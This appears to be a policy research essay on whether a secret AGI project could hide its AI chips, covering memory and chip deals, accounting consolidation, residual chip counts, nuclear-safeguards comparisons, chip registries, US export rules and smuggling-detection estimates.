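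Memory was scarce, and OpenAI needed a lot of it for the 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 of AMD systems and 10 of accelerators built with Broadcom that it was also planning. This is a simpler explanation than a project far larger than its public business or an attempt to leave competitors short of memory, though both remain possible.

Some of these plans were not firm either. In December 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia and OpenAI had not completed a definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). Anyone who added up the announcements would have counted hardware that nobody had ordered, and might have counted the memory twice, since Nvidia normally buys the HBM for its own accelerators.

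A better test is to compare deliveries with known needs. If OpenAI received enough HBM for five million accelerators, but its suppliers and landlords could account for only two million, it would need to explain where the rest had gone. The explanation could be innocent, such as resale or a stockpile, but the investigator would be working from delivered memory rather than a target.

In June 2026 OpenAI publicly presented its first accelerator, Jalapeño, which it had developed with Broadcom for inference, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI та Samsung спільно розроблятимуть нове покоління ШІ-чипів* (2026). TSMC makes the chip and Samsung reportedly supplies its HBM (TrendForce, 2026). OpenAI controls more of the design than it would with an Nvidia GPU, but at least three other companies know something about how many chips it orders.

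Financial motives explain this move well. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centers, but lenders offered far better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease. OpenAI gave up on owning the buildings and focused on designing what goes inside them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. Custom chips can also be cheaper. Amazon claims its own Trainium accelerators cut costs by 30% to 40% on some workloads. A developer with a rich secret backer would probably not have struggled so much to borrow.

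### The rush to reserve memory in 2026

Other companies have since reserved memory on a similar scale. The table gives the headline size of several agreements and how firm each one was.

| Agreement | Headline size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with Samsung and SK Hynix, October 2025 | 900,000 wafers a month | Preliminary target |
| Broadcom with Samsung, July 2026 | $200 billion over five years | Agreed, according to industry sources |
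| Nvidia with SK Group, July 2026 | More than $500 billion | Letter of intent |
| Nvidia with all its suppliers, October 2026 | $390 billion | Commitments, some of them cancellable |

The figures are not directly comparable. For example, the $500 billion SK agreement covers both memory and Nvidia GPUs that SK Telecom will receive for a data center in Korea, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nearly $1 trillion in deals*.

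The figures for Nvidia's commitments come from its own results and are better evidence. The commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory purchases, as Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia can cancel or change some of these agreements before it places firm orders. In November, Nvidia (2026) also announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to expand the supply of substrates, the small boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the server.

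So many companies are reserving capacity that a reservation is very weak evidence of a secret project. The shortage could also help to hide one. In a normal market, a customer that suddenly received less memory than it had ordered might ask who had taken the rest. In late 2026, SK Hynix's customers are asking for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, so they all expect to get less than they asked for. If the company quietly gave 5% of its output to a government, its other customers would probably blame the shortage.

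The supplier would still know, and two suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix, together earned 79% of the world's HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

### SoftBank's purchases

The Japanese investment group SoftBank has holdings in chip design, data centers and AI development. It controls the chip designer Arm, and in July 2024 it bought Graphcore, a British start-up that designs AI accelerators, for an undisclosed price. In November 2025 it completed its $6.5 billion purchase of Ampere, an American company that designs server processors using Arm's technology. SoftBank also develops data centers through SB Energy and is a major investor in OpenAI.

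Those are many of the parts of an AGI project, but SoftBank still cannot make advanced logic chips or HBM, or do advanced packaging, so it would have to buy all three from companies that already supply its competitors. The acquisitions also make commercial sense. Graphcore had struggled to sell its chips and was worth far less than at its peak, while Ampere gave SoftBank a server-chip business that fits well with Arm.

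SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, has also said repeatedly that he wants to build artificial superintelligence, and he presented the purchase of Ampere as a step towards it. This public project explains the acquisitions, so they are not evidence of a secret one, although a secret project could exist alongside it.

SB Energy's largest deal is evidence against a hidden SoftBank system. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at an SB Energy campus in Ohio, which will hold about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. SoftBank is unlikely to have promised Nvidia so much space if it planned to fill its own data centers with Graphcore accelerators.

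A large Graphcore order at TSMC with no product or customer to explain it would be much more suspicious. British subsidiaries normally have to file annual accounts, so a jump in Graphcore's spending might become public, though probably many months after the chips arrived.

### The US government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel is the only American company that both designs and manufactures advanced logic chips, and it has its own advanced packaging plants. The government used existing funds: $5.7 billion in grants awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the Defense Department.

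The federal government rarely takes shares in large companies outside a financial crisis, and Republican administrations usually dislike doing so. This suggests that officials care a great deal about having chip factories in the United States. They may also have wanted more control over those factories in case AI became a security emergency. But valuing the factories does not show that officials are using them secretly, and taking shares also fits the official explanation that taxpayers should get something in return for the grants.

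The terms of the government's stake in Intel do little to help it run a secret project. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% of the company, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. That condition looks designed to stop Intel from selling its factories, which is an ordinary aim of industrial policy.

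The government could place a classified order by contract, without owning shares. The Secure Enclave programme, announced in 2024, already gave Intel a reason to make defence chips under tight security. The government's stake in Intel should therefore raise the estimated probability of a secret AGI project only slightly.

Intel can make processors and package them in the United States, but it doesn't make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so an AI accelerator it built for a secret government project would need HBM from another company. Large HBM deliveries to an Intel packaging plant, with no announced accelerator to use them, would be better evidence of such a project than any change in Intel's shareholders.

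### Huawei's network of chip plants

Huawei's case reportedly involves concealment. After US export controls cut the company off from TSMC in 2020, it needed Chinese factories, which needed foreign equipment that Huawei could not easily buy in its own name.

In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, warned its members that Huawei was assembling a network of chip plants under other companies' names. The group believed Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building at least three more, with about $30 billion in state support. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to three companies it linked to Huawei: SwaySure, Pensun and Qingdao Si'En. The Financial Times later used satellite images to report on three new plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, that it connected to Huawei.

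Sanctions are enough to explain the hidden ownership. An equipment maker that knew Huawei was the real customer would often need a licence to sell to it, and might not get one. Huawei has also reportedly used a front company to order chips from TSMC. In both cases Huawei would have been trying to get around export controls, which it would have had reason to do even if it only wanted to make phones.

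A secret AGI project could produce the same company registrations, equipment orders and buildings as Huawei's chip suppliers. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what the plants make and who uses it. Huawei sells its Ascend accelerators openly, so it would be useful to compare the number its suppliers produce with the number in known data centers. If the plants produced far more than Huawei's customers had installed, the missing chips would be stronger evidence of a secret project than the suppliers' hidden ownership.

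Huawei may also come closer than any Western company to controlling the whole chain. It designs its own accelerators and builds them into servers and data centers. In September 2025 it announced that its next Ascend chips would use HBM of its own design. It still relies heavily on SMIC, a separate Chinese company, to make its advanced processors. If plants in its own network took over that work, foreign observers would lose one of the last large transactions between Huawei and an independent company.

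### Which observations separate the two explanations

Nearly every AI company wants cheap chips, a guaranteed supply and fewer competitors, as a secret AGI project would. Even a large deal that serves these aims is therefore weak evidence of a secret project, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. What the buyer does afterwards is more informative, above all whether other people can buy what the deal produces.

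A company that took a good chip off the market and sold nothing based on it would look suspicious after a year or two. Observers using this test have to be patient, because new chips take years to develop and many acquisitions fail. The test can also miss a company that sells most of its chips and keeps the rest.

Willingness to lose money is another useful sign. Jie cites a TrendForce forecast that average HBM prices will rise by 121% in 2027, so a company that kept memory it couldn't use would forgo a large profit. Businesses do keep emergency stocks, but one that stored billions of dollars of memory during a shortage would probably have a use for it that outsiders had not found.

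Investigators can also check whether secrecy lasts longer than commercial reasons would explain. Companies keep a deal secret while they negotiate it and a chip secret until its launch, but afterwards they usually want customers and investors to know about both. If a company still refuses to describe a chip after paying for large-scale production, commercial caution is less likely to be the reason.

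A deal's avoidance of antitrust review is comparatively poor evidence of a secret project, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all used licence-and-hire deals with start-ups that escaped such scrutiny. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged the antitrust agencies to stop companies from using these deals to avoid the usual reviews, and the Federal Trade Commission said in January 2026 that it would examine the practice. If regulators start to require notification, a secret project would lose some of the benefit of these deals, as would every other company that uses them.

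### How consolidation hides later transfers

Consolidation is easiest to see while it is happening, because lawyers file notices, employees leave, competitors complain and journalists write about the price. After the deal closes, the change of ownership can make the chips harder to track.

Suppose a cloud company buys $2 billion of accelerators every year from an independent designer. Both companies record the sales, and the designer reports $2 billion of revenue. If the cloud company then buys the designer, it still receives the accelerators, but the sales no longer count as revenue in the group's accounts. Accountants remove transactions between a parent and its subsidiaries from these accounts because otherwise a company could increase its revenue by selling things to itself. Nvidia follows this standard rule in its own accounts.

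The group's accounts still include its payments to outside suppliers for wafers, memory and packaging, and record the finished hardware as an asset. But investors see these amounts only as part of much larger totals. The accounts also value the chips at cost instead of the selling price, so the same chips look like a smaller purchase.

Nvidia could very easily hide a modest project using its own chips, because no customer would appear in its sales figures and no chip would need to cross a border under another company's name. At The Next Platform's prices, 100,000 H100e would sell for less than $3 billion. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the quarter to October 2026, so those chips might cost it about $700 million, a little over 2% of the $31.6 billion of inventory it held in July.

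An investigator who relies on Nvidia's sales would miss any chips it kept, though this doesn't make Nvidia a likely suspect. Google is similarly hard to track because it uses many of its own TPUs, but Broadcom's revenue from making them gives outsiders a partial check.

A supplier that covers several stages of chip production can hide transfers between them without any takeover. Samsung makes HBM and logic chips and offers advanced packaging, and it plans to offer Broadcom all three. A buyer could sign a single contract with Samsung rather than deal with SK Hynix for memory and TSMC for wafers and packaging. The memory would then move between Samsung's own divisions, and only one supplier would need to keep the secret.

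Governments can remove more of the record. Under the US Securities Exchange Act, the head of a federal agency responsible for national security can excuse a company from some of its normal accounting duties by written directive. This power would be of little use if the project bought a few servers through a front company, but it could matter a lot if officials took over part of a chipmaker.

No Western AI developer owns every stage of chip production, so even the most consolidated ones buy wafers and memory from other companies. Those purchases are the best remaining evidence after a takeover, but they are much easier to interpret with a record of the supplier's normal output, prices and customers from before the takeover. Without one, it is hard for an investigator to tell whether the new owner has diverted half of the chips to itself or the supplier has just had a bad year.

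## Counting chips from factory to owner

A secret project might avoid placing any order that looks odd, but its chips would still be part of the world total. Outsiders can estimate how many AI accelerators the industry has sold and subtract those with known owners. The remainder, called the residual, should include any chips the project bought under a false name.

The calculation is short:

R = P − T − C

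P is the number of chips the industry has sold, T is the number traced to named companies, C is the number attributed to Chinese buyers as a group, and R is the remainder. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten calculated these terms from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Of 20.2 million accelerators, named companies owned 15.7 million and Chinese buyers owned 1.12 million, which left 3.36 million with other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expected further research to trace much of this remainder and leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for, which they used as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

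### Chips or H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten describe these figures as numbers of chips, but they are almost certainly H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The figures add up only if the 20.2 million is also a measure of capacity:

| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 14.3 million |
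| CoreWeave, the largest neocloud | 0.85 million |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million |
| *Subtotal: named companies* | *15.7 million* |
| Chinese buyers, through official channels | 1.12 million |
| Other owners | 3.36 million |
| *Total* | *20.2 million* |

The number of physical chips is smaller than the number of H100e, because most recent accelerators are faster than an H100. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100e, for example, are about 520,000 GPUs. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, so fewer than 1.5 million of them would account for the whole residual.

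The total is also nearly a year old. The shipments listed in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* for the last quarter of 2025 add up to about 4.5 million H100e, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the industry would have sold another 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of about 42 million. As a partial check, the same growth rate implies that TPU shipments should have risen from 976,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025 to about 1.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts them at 2 million.

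If other owners still hold the same share, the residual is now about 7 million H100e. It could easily be larger, since Nvidia said in early 2026 that its smaller customers were driving its growth.

### How analysts estimate production

Most estimates of P start with revenue and prices. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales works these out separately for each quarter and chip model. For example, AMD disclosed $390 million in 2025 sales of the MI308X, an accelerator it designed for the Chinese market. AMD would have reported the same revenue whether it sold 32,500 chips at about $12,000 each or 39,000 at $10,000 each.

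An analyst can also estimate the number of chips from factory output. Each of Nvidia's B200 accelerators needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so eight million stacks are enough for at most a million B200s. The number of wafers that TSMC prints and packages also limits how many chips can be made. TSMC and the memory makers don't publish their shipments to each customer, so these estimates rely on industry analysts too. The estimates also have to allow for chips that fail testing.

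An estimate based on revenue leaves out chips that a designer keeps, or gives to a government without recording an ordinary sale, while an estimate based on memory or packaging includes them. A large gap between the two estimates could therefore be a sign of a secret project, although inventory is a more likely explanation. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of a quarter's sales.

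Chips also take time to reach a data center. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes a delay of one quarter, which means only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other 4 million would have been in warehouses, on trucks or in unfinished buildings. That is more than the entire residual, so an investigator who compared chips sold with chips in working data centers would find millions missing even if nobody had hidden any.

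### What "traced" means

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership infers who owns most of the 15.7 million H100e from shares of revenue, rather than by tracking the chips to their owners. Nvidia tells investors what fraction of its data-center revenue comes from its biggest cloud customers, usually about half. Epoch AI divides this among the companies using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result to fit what each company says it spends on buildings and equipment. The resulting estimates for 2025 are 21% of Nvidia's data-center sales for Microsoft, about 13% for Meta, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% for Oracle.

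These shares are uncertain enough to matter to a search. When Epoch AI instead estimated Microsoft's share from its capital spending, it got about 18%. Nvidia was shipping nearly 3 million H100e a quarter by the end of 2025, so a difference of three percentage points is about 89,000 H100e a quarter.

CoreWeave is much better documented, because it is a listed company that does little except rent out AI computing. It disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate that CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A cruder check, based on the ratio of computing to power at Stargate Abilene, gave 734,000. The two estimates are close for work of this kind, but they differ by 47,000 H100e, which is more than the 36,000 that could match Grok 3's training run in 100 days.

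The residual includes many ordinary owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists companies that buy their own hardware, dozens of neoclouds, and research organisations such as the US national laboratories. "Sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support but companies mostly own, made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e. The residual also includes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks could total more than a million H100e.

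### How errors reach the residual

An error in any term passes straight into the answer:

ΔR = ΔP − ΔT − ΔC

A 10% error in total production is therefore about 2 million H100e, four times the size of a secret project with 500,000. With the updated total of 42 million, the same error is 4.2 million H100e, more than eight times the size of such a project.

Errors in the other terms add to this. Suppose P could be wrong by 10% (about 2.0 million), T by 5% (0.8 million) and C by 50% (0.6 million). If the three errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2.2 million. Most of this comes from production, so a better estimate of China's share would barely reduce the error in the residual.

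The errors are correlated, however, because Epoch AI calculates much of T as a fraction of P. If Nvidia sold 10% more than Epoch AI estimates, the model assigns 10% more to Microsoft, Meta and the others, and the residual also grows by only 10%, or about 340,000. This error looks much smaller only because the model assumes that the extra chips went to the usual customers. If a secret project had bought all of them, the model would still attribute most of them to the big cloud companies.

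Epoch AI has made large revisions to its estimates for custom chips. In March 2026 it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 production from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed its volumes. Two months earlier it had raised its estimate of the total computing capacity of TPUs by 36%, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data. Neither revision would have changed the residual, because Epoch AI assigned every Trainium to Amazon and every TPU to Google, so P and T would have moved together. This is starting to change, because Anthropic has begun to buy TPUs for itself.

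A mistake in the subtraction can distort the count of unexplained chips more than a mistake about the chips themselves. On April 15, 2026, nine days after announcing its ownership data in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data puts the error at around 1 million H100e. Anyone using the data to look for a secret project during those nine days would have had about 1 million H100e too many to explain.

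Customs data provide a partial check that doesn't depend on revenue shares. Estimates published by Epoch AI in October 2026 indicate that about 10% of the world's AI computing since 2022 had gone to China, including chips made there. The ownership data give Chinese buyers only 5.5%. Smuggling could explain much of the difference, though the first figure also counts chips by location and the second by owner.

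### Owners and users

Even a perfect list of owners would not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI credits rented computing to the cloud company, so nearly all the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025 is listed under other companies. If a secret project rented chips from Microsoft or Oracle, those chips would be counted in T, and subtracting T would remove the project from the search.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips that China had bought, made, smuggled and rented abroad, and estimated that they were equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, two and a half times Epoch AI's figure for official purchases. A separate estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models seem to need, gave nearly the same number. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk was confident only that the answer was right to within a factor of ten.

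Epoch AI has since started to estimate who uses chips as well as who owns them. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the leading AI developers, which helps an investigator who suspects one of them of using more computing than it admits. It helps less with an unknown customer, whose share would be combined with that of every other business renting from the cloud.

### How nuclear inspectors handle missing material

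Nuclear inspectors have worked with residuals for decades. At a plant that handles plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes the amount present at the start of a period, adds deliveries, subtracts shipments, and compares the result with what the operator measures at the end. It calls the difference "material unaccounted for", which is almost never zero because scales are imperfect and some plutonium sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste.

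Inspectors therefore compare the difference with the normal measurement error, σ. If they raise an alarm whenever the difference exceeds 1.65σ, they will get a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing is missing. To have a 95% chance of catching a real diversion, they need the missing amount to be at least another 1.65σ above the alarm level, so the smallest diversion they can detect reliably is about 3.3σ.

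The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A large reprocessing plant can handle 8,000 kg in a year, so with a measurement error of 1%, or 80 kg, inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 264 kg or more, enough for 33 bombs. The IAEA therefore doesn't rely on material accounting alone at such plants, and also uses cameras, seals and resident inspectors.

Chip counts are much worse. If σ is 10% of production, the smallest hidden stock that subtraction could reliably detect at the end of 2025 was 6.7 million H100e, a third of everything sold. To reliably detect 500,000 H100e, σ would have had to be about 150,000, or 0.75% of the total. With a total of 42 million H100e, σ would have to be 0.36%.

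An unexplained difference is also a poor basis for an accusation. In 2003 Japan disclosed that, after 25 years of operation, its Tokai reprocessing plant had 206 kg less plutonium than expected from its records. Officials attributed most of the gap to plutonium in waste, radioactive decay and mistakes in the original estimates of how much had gone in.

Nuclear inspectors use this statistical method for powders and liquids, which they have to weigh. They treat fuel assemblies as separate items, each with its own number, and expect to find every one. Accelerators could be counted the same way, because manufacturers already have their serial numbers. Outside analysts estimate chips statistically only because they have revenue figures instead.

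### How much China could divert

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Such an agreement would do little good if one side could secretly keep enough chips to break it. The group estimated that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the agreement, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. It put an 80% probability on the true figure falling within that range.

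In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so 0.1% to 1.4% would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch, the covert project has about 500,000. The same percentages of the 42 million H100e sold by September 2026 would be 42,000 to 590,000.

Several assumptions keep the range low. The scenario assumes that American officials carry out its policies competently, which is a demanding assumption about a system that doesn't exist yet. It also gives China only a year to prepare. If China expected an agreement and began three years earlier, many of the chips would still be useful, since accelerators probably last three to six years. The word "unambiguous" matters too, because American agencies might have strong suspicions about a project well before they had proof.

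The whole range is also far smaller than the error in public chip counts. A 10% error in production is seven times the upper end of the range. Subtracting one chip count from another could not detect a diversion this small, so the United States would have to find it through inspections, informants and intelligence work. The group regards its modelling as a best guess, and its members had quite different intuitions about the answer.

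A more basic objection from readers is that the amount of hidden computing may not matter much. If researchers discover a far more efficient way to train AI, a few hundred thousand H100e could be enough for a dangerous system. The AI Futures Project's proposal makes this worse in one respect, because it would make AI research public and a covert project could read it. The group answers that progress depends heavily on computing, which doesn't spread the way ideas do, and that governments should steer research away from methods that would help a small project. Another reader pointed out that the US and Chinese governments could both run covert projects if they both had such an algorithm. The estimate covers only Chinese diversion, so it leaves out a covert US project.

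### Ways to shrink the residual

The easiest improvement would be to collect sales records that already exist. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro know whom they invoiced, and a government with all of their records could replace Epoch AI's revenue shares with the names of buyers. It would still have to find out which buyers were front companies and who rented computing power from the others.

A chip registry goes further by following each accelerator by serial number. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a version that tracks chips from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center, with a presumption against any transfer out of the system. Seven of the eight detailed proposals they reviewed for controlling AI hardware include a registry of chip locations. A registry has the great advantage of working about as well for a small project as for a large one. An inspector looking for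 buildings will have more trouble finding 1,000 chips than 100,000, but if either number went missing, there would be gaps in the list of serial numbers.

The tens of millions of H100e already sold are harder to count, because their owners would have to declare them and a secret project would not do so. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip enters the registry, investigators have to search for undeclared stock only once, when the agreement begins. The old chips would gradually wear out.

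A registry can also go out of date, because somebody can move a chip after an inspector has recorded it. Location verification is meant to detect this by having the chip answer a signal from a computer in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a nearby chip might fail the test, but a distant one can't pass unless somebody has copied its secret key. The method cannot show what the chip is doing. If a chip stops answering, the owner may have moved it, unplugged it or thrown it away.

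Chipmakers have given conflicting accounts of whether mandatory chip tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association told Congress that it was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account is not neutral evidence, since he co-sponsors the bill that would require tracking and had nothing in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when journalists asked it to confirm the account.

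Factory monitoring would improve the total. Inspectors at TSMC's packaging plants and the three HBM makers could count their output, so P would no longer depend on guesses about prices. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include inspections of chip factories, which is surprising because so few factories would need them.

All of these measures need cooperation from companies or foreign governments. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* therefore recommends that American intelligence agencies also develop ways to monitor AI computing on their own.

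### What is law in December 2026

The United States has adopted parts of this, all aimed at exports to China. A Commerce Department rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, it requires a licence to supply any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing. It also requires a licence for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month.

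Those licences and monthly reports amount to a partial sales register for five countries. Under the rule, chip factories and packaging firms can also no longer certify for themselves that advanced chips for Chinese designers need no licence. The factories now have to find out more about their customers, which is the closest American law comes to factory monitoring. For now, the rule does not cover data centers in the United States.

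Location verification is not yet law. It is one option in the Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill along with two other chip measures. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last approval came on December 3. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

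The Act may turn out to require very little tracking. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits, and give it up to a year to impose one. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive at random or with little notice.

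The committee's version also applies only to chips in foreign countries, so a secret American project could avoid the Act by keeping its accelerators at home. None of these measures creates a registry of chips inside the United States.

### Classified programs and secret factories

A classified program would probably still have bought its accelerators through traceable channels, because no other source supplies chips on that scale. An American agency also has no obvious reason to build inferior chips when it can order Nvidia's. There should therefore be a contract, a delivery and a seller who knows about both.

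Outsiders might not be able to trace the chips in a secret program even if it used commercial hardware. Amazon and Microsoft already run cloud services for classified government work. If one of them installed 100,000 accelerators for an intelligence agency, Epoch AI would correctly record that the company owned them, but they would be indistinguishable within a total of several million. If a national laboratory bought them instead, they would be counted with its ordinary supercomputers in the residual, which covers chips not attributed to a named owner. The records might also be classified. Chip counting can support the claim that a program used commercial hardware, but showing that the program existed would usually take somebody with access to the contract.

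A government that wanted to avoid these channels altogether would need its own factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert one infeasible today, and the equipment alone makes this easy to believe. ASML makes only a few dozen extreme-ultraviolet machines a year, each the size of a bus, and its engineers help keep them running. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made fairly advanced chips on older machines, with more steps and more waste, but a covert factory that did the same would still need thousands of skilled workers, a steady supply of very pure chemicals, and HBM.

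Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if AI came to need so little computing that a secret factory was practical, the search for hidden data centers would fail first, because a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data center its chips went into. Governments could make a secret factory harder to equip by tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips. The Match Act, another measure in the defence bill, would press American allies to stop selling such machines to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). That would restrict the supply but wouldn't create a record of the machines already in China.

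Secret production at a known factory is a more realistic worry. A wafer holds about 60 processors the size of an H100, so making 500,000 would take roughly 10,000 wafers, allowing for defects. TSMC ships more than ten million wafers of all kinds a year. A government with the factory's cooperation could describe the 10,000 wafers as phone chips, and satellite images of the plant would show nothing unusual. The government would have more trouble disguising the 2.5 million stacks of HBM that 500,000 H100s need.

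## What chip smuggling shows about detection

Counting chips can't reveal a project with a few hundred thousand H100e, so somebody would have to notice its purchases. Chip smuggling is the best available test of whether anyone would, because smugglers also need to buy thousands of chips without revealing who will use them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, but Chinese buyers have obtained many of them through diversion, which means sending chips to a different user or country from the one the buyer declared to the seller or regulator.

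Well-known companies also buy smuggled chips, so smuggled chips are not evidence of a secret AGI project. In April 2026 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited reports that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US law bars from China. DeepSeek's existence and what it is trying to build are publicly known.

### How much smuggling goes unnoticed

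The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once at each of these points.

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed 12 cases from indictments and investigative journalism, which together involved about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

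The resale estimate starts with the number of dealers. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in China, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 sellers operated that year, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, so it increased the total to include the rest.

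None of these inputs is known precisely, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to see how widely the totals vary. The diversion route gave a median of 530,000 H100e and the resale route gave 700,000. Epoch AI's combined median is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That combined median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and roughly a third of China's.

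ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100e, which is fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate. But both estimates drew on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The most important input for a search is the detection rate, the share of diverted computing that authorities or journalists have found. Epoch AI's report gives a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10% to 80% in its main text, but a median of 24.5% and a range of 10% to 60% in a footnote. Because the medians nearly agree, the discrepancy mainly affects the lowest plausible totals for diverted computing.

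Dividing the number of detected chips by the detection rate gives the total number smuggled. The table's middle column assumes that all the alleged smuggling, 282,000 H100e, took place. The right-hand column starts with about 130,000 H100e, which is roughly how much investigators had really found if Epoch AI's median estimate of diversion is right.

| Share of diversion detected | Total if every allegation is true (H100e) | Total after discounting doubtful allegations (H100e) |
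|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 530,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 220,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 170,000 |

The same known cases therefore imply eight times as much smuggling if the detection rate is 10% rather than 80%. Nobody has measured the rate. Epoch AI based its median estimate of the rate partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expected chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illegal trades because catching a regular smuggler can also reveal earlier shipments.

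The resale estimate provides a rough check on the 25% detection rate because it doesn't use that rate. If 700,000 H100e reached China and investigators found 130,000 of them, they detected about 19%. That is close to 25%, but the resale estimate's 90% interval runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million H100e, so the detection rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 57%.

Two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e in the list of cases. If investigators had missed both, the public record would contain only about 30,000. A detection rate measured in chips therefore depends heavily on whether anyone finds the biggest schemes. A secret project might be a single scheme, so a 25% detection rate for smuggled chips doesn't mean a 25% chance of discovering the project.

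### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

Megaspeed is a Singapore neocloud that grew out of a Chinese gaming company. It took its present name in 2023 and soon became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

According to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by a trade-data firm, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs. The other 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100e if most of them were fast Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI assumed.

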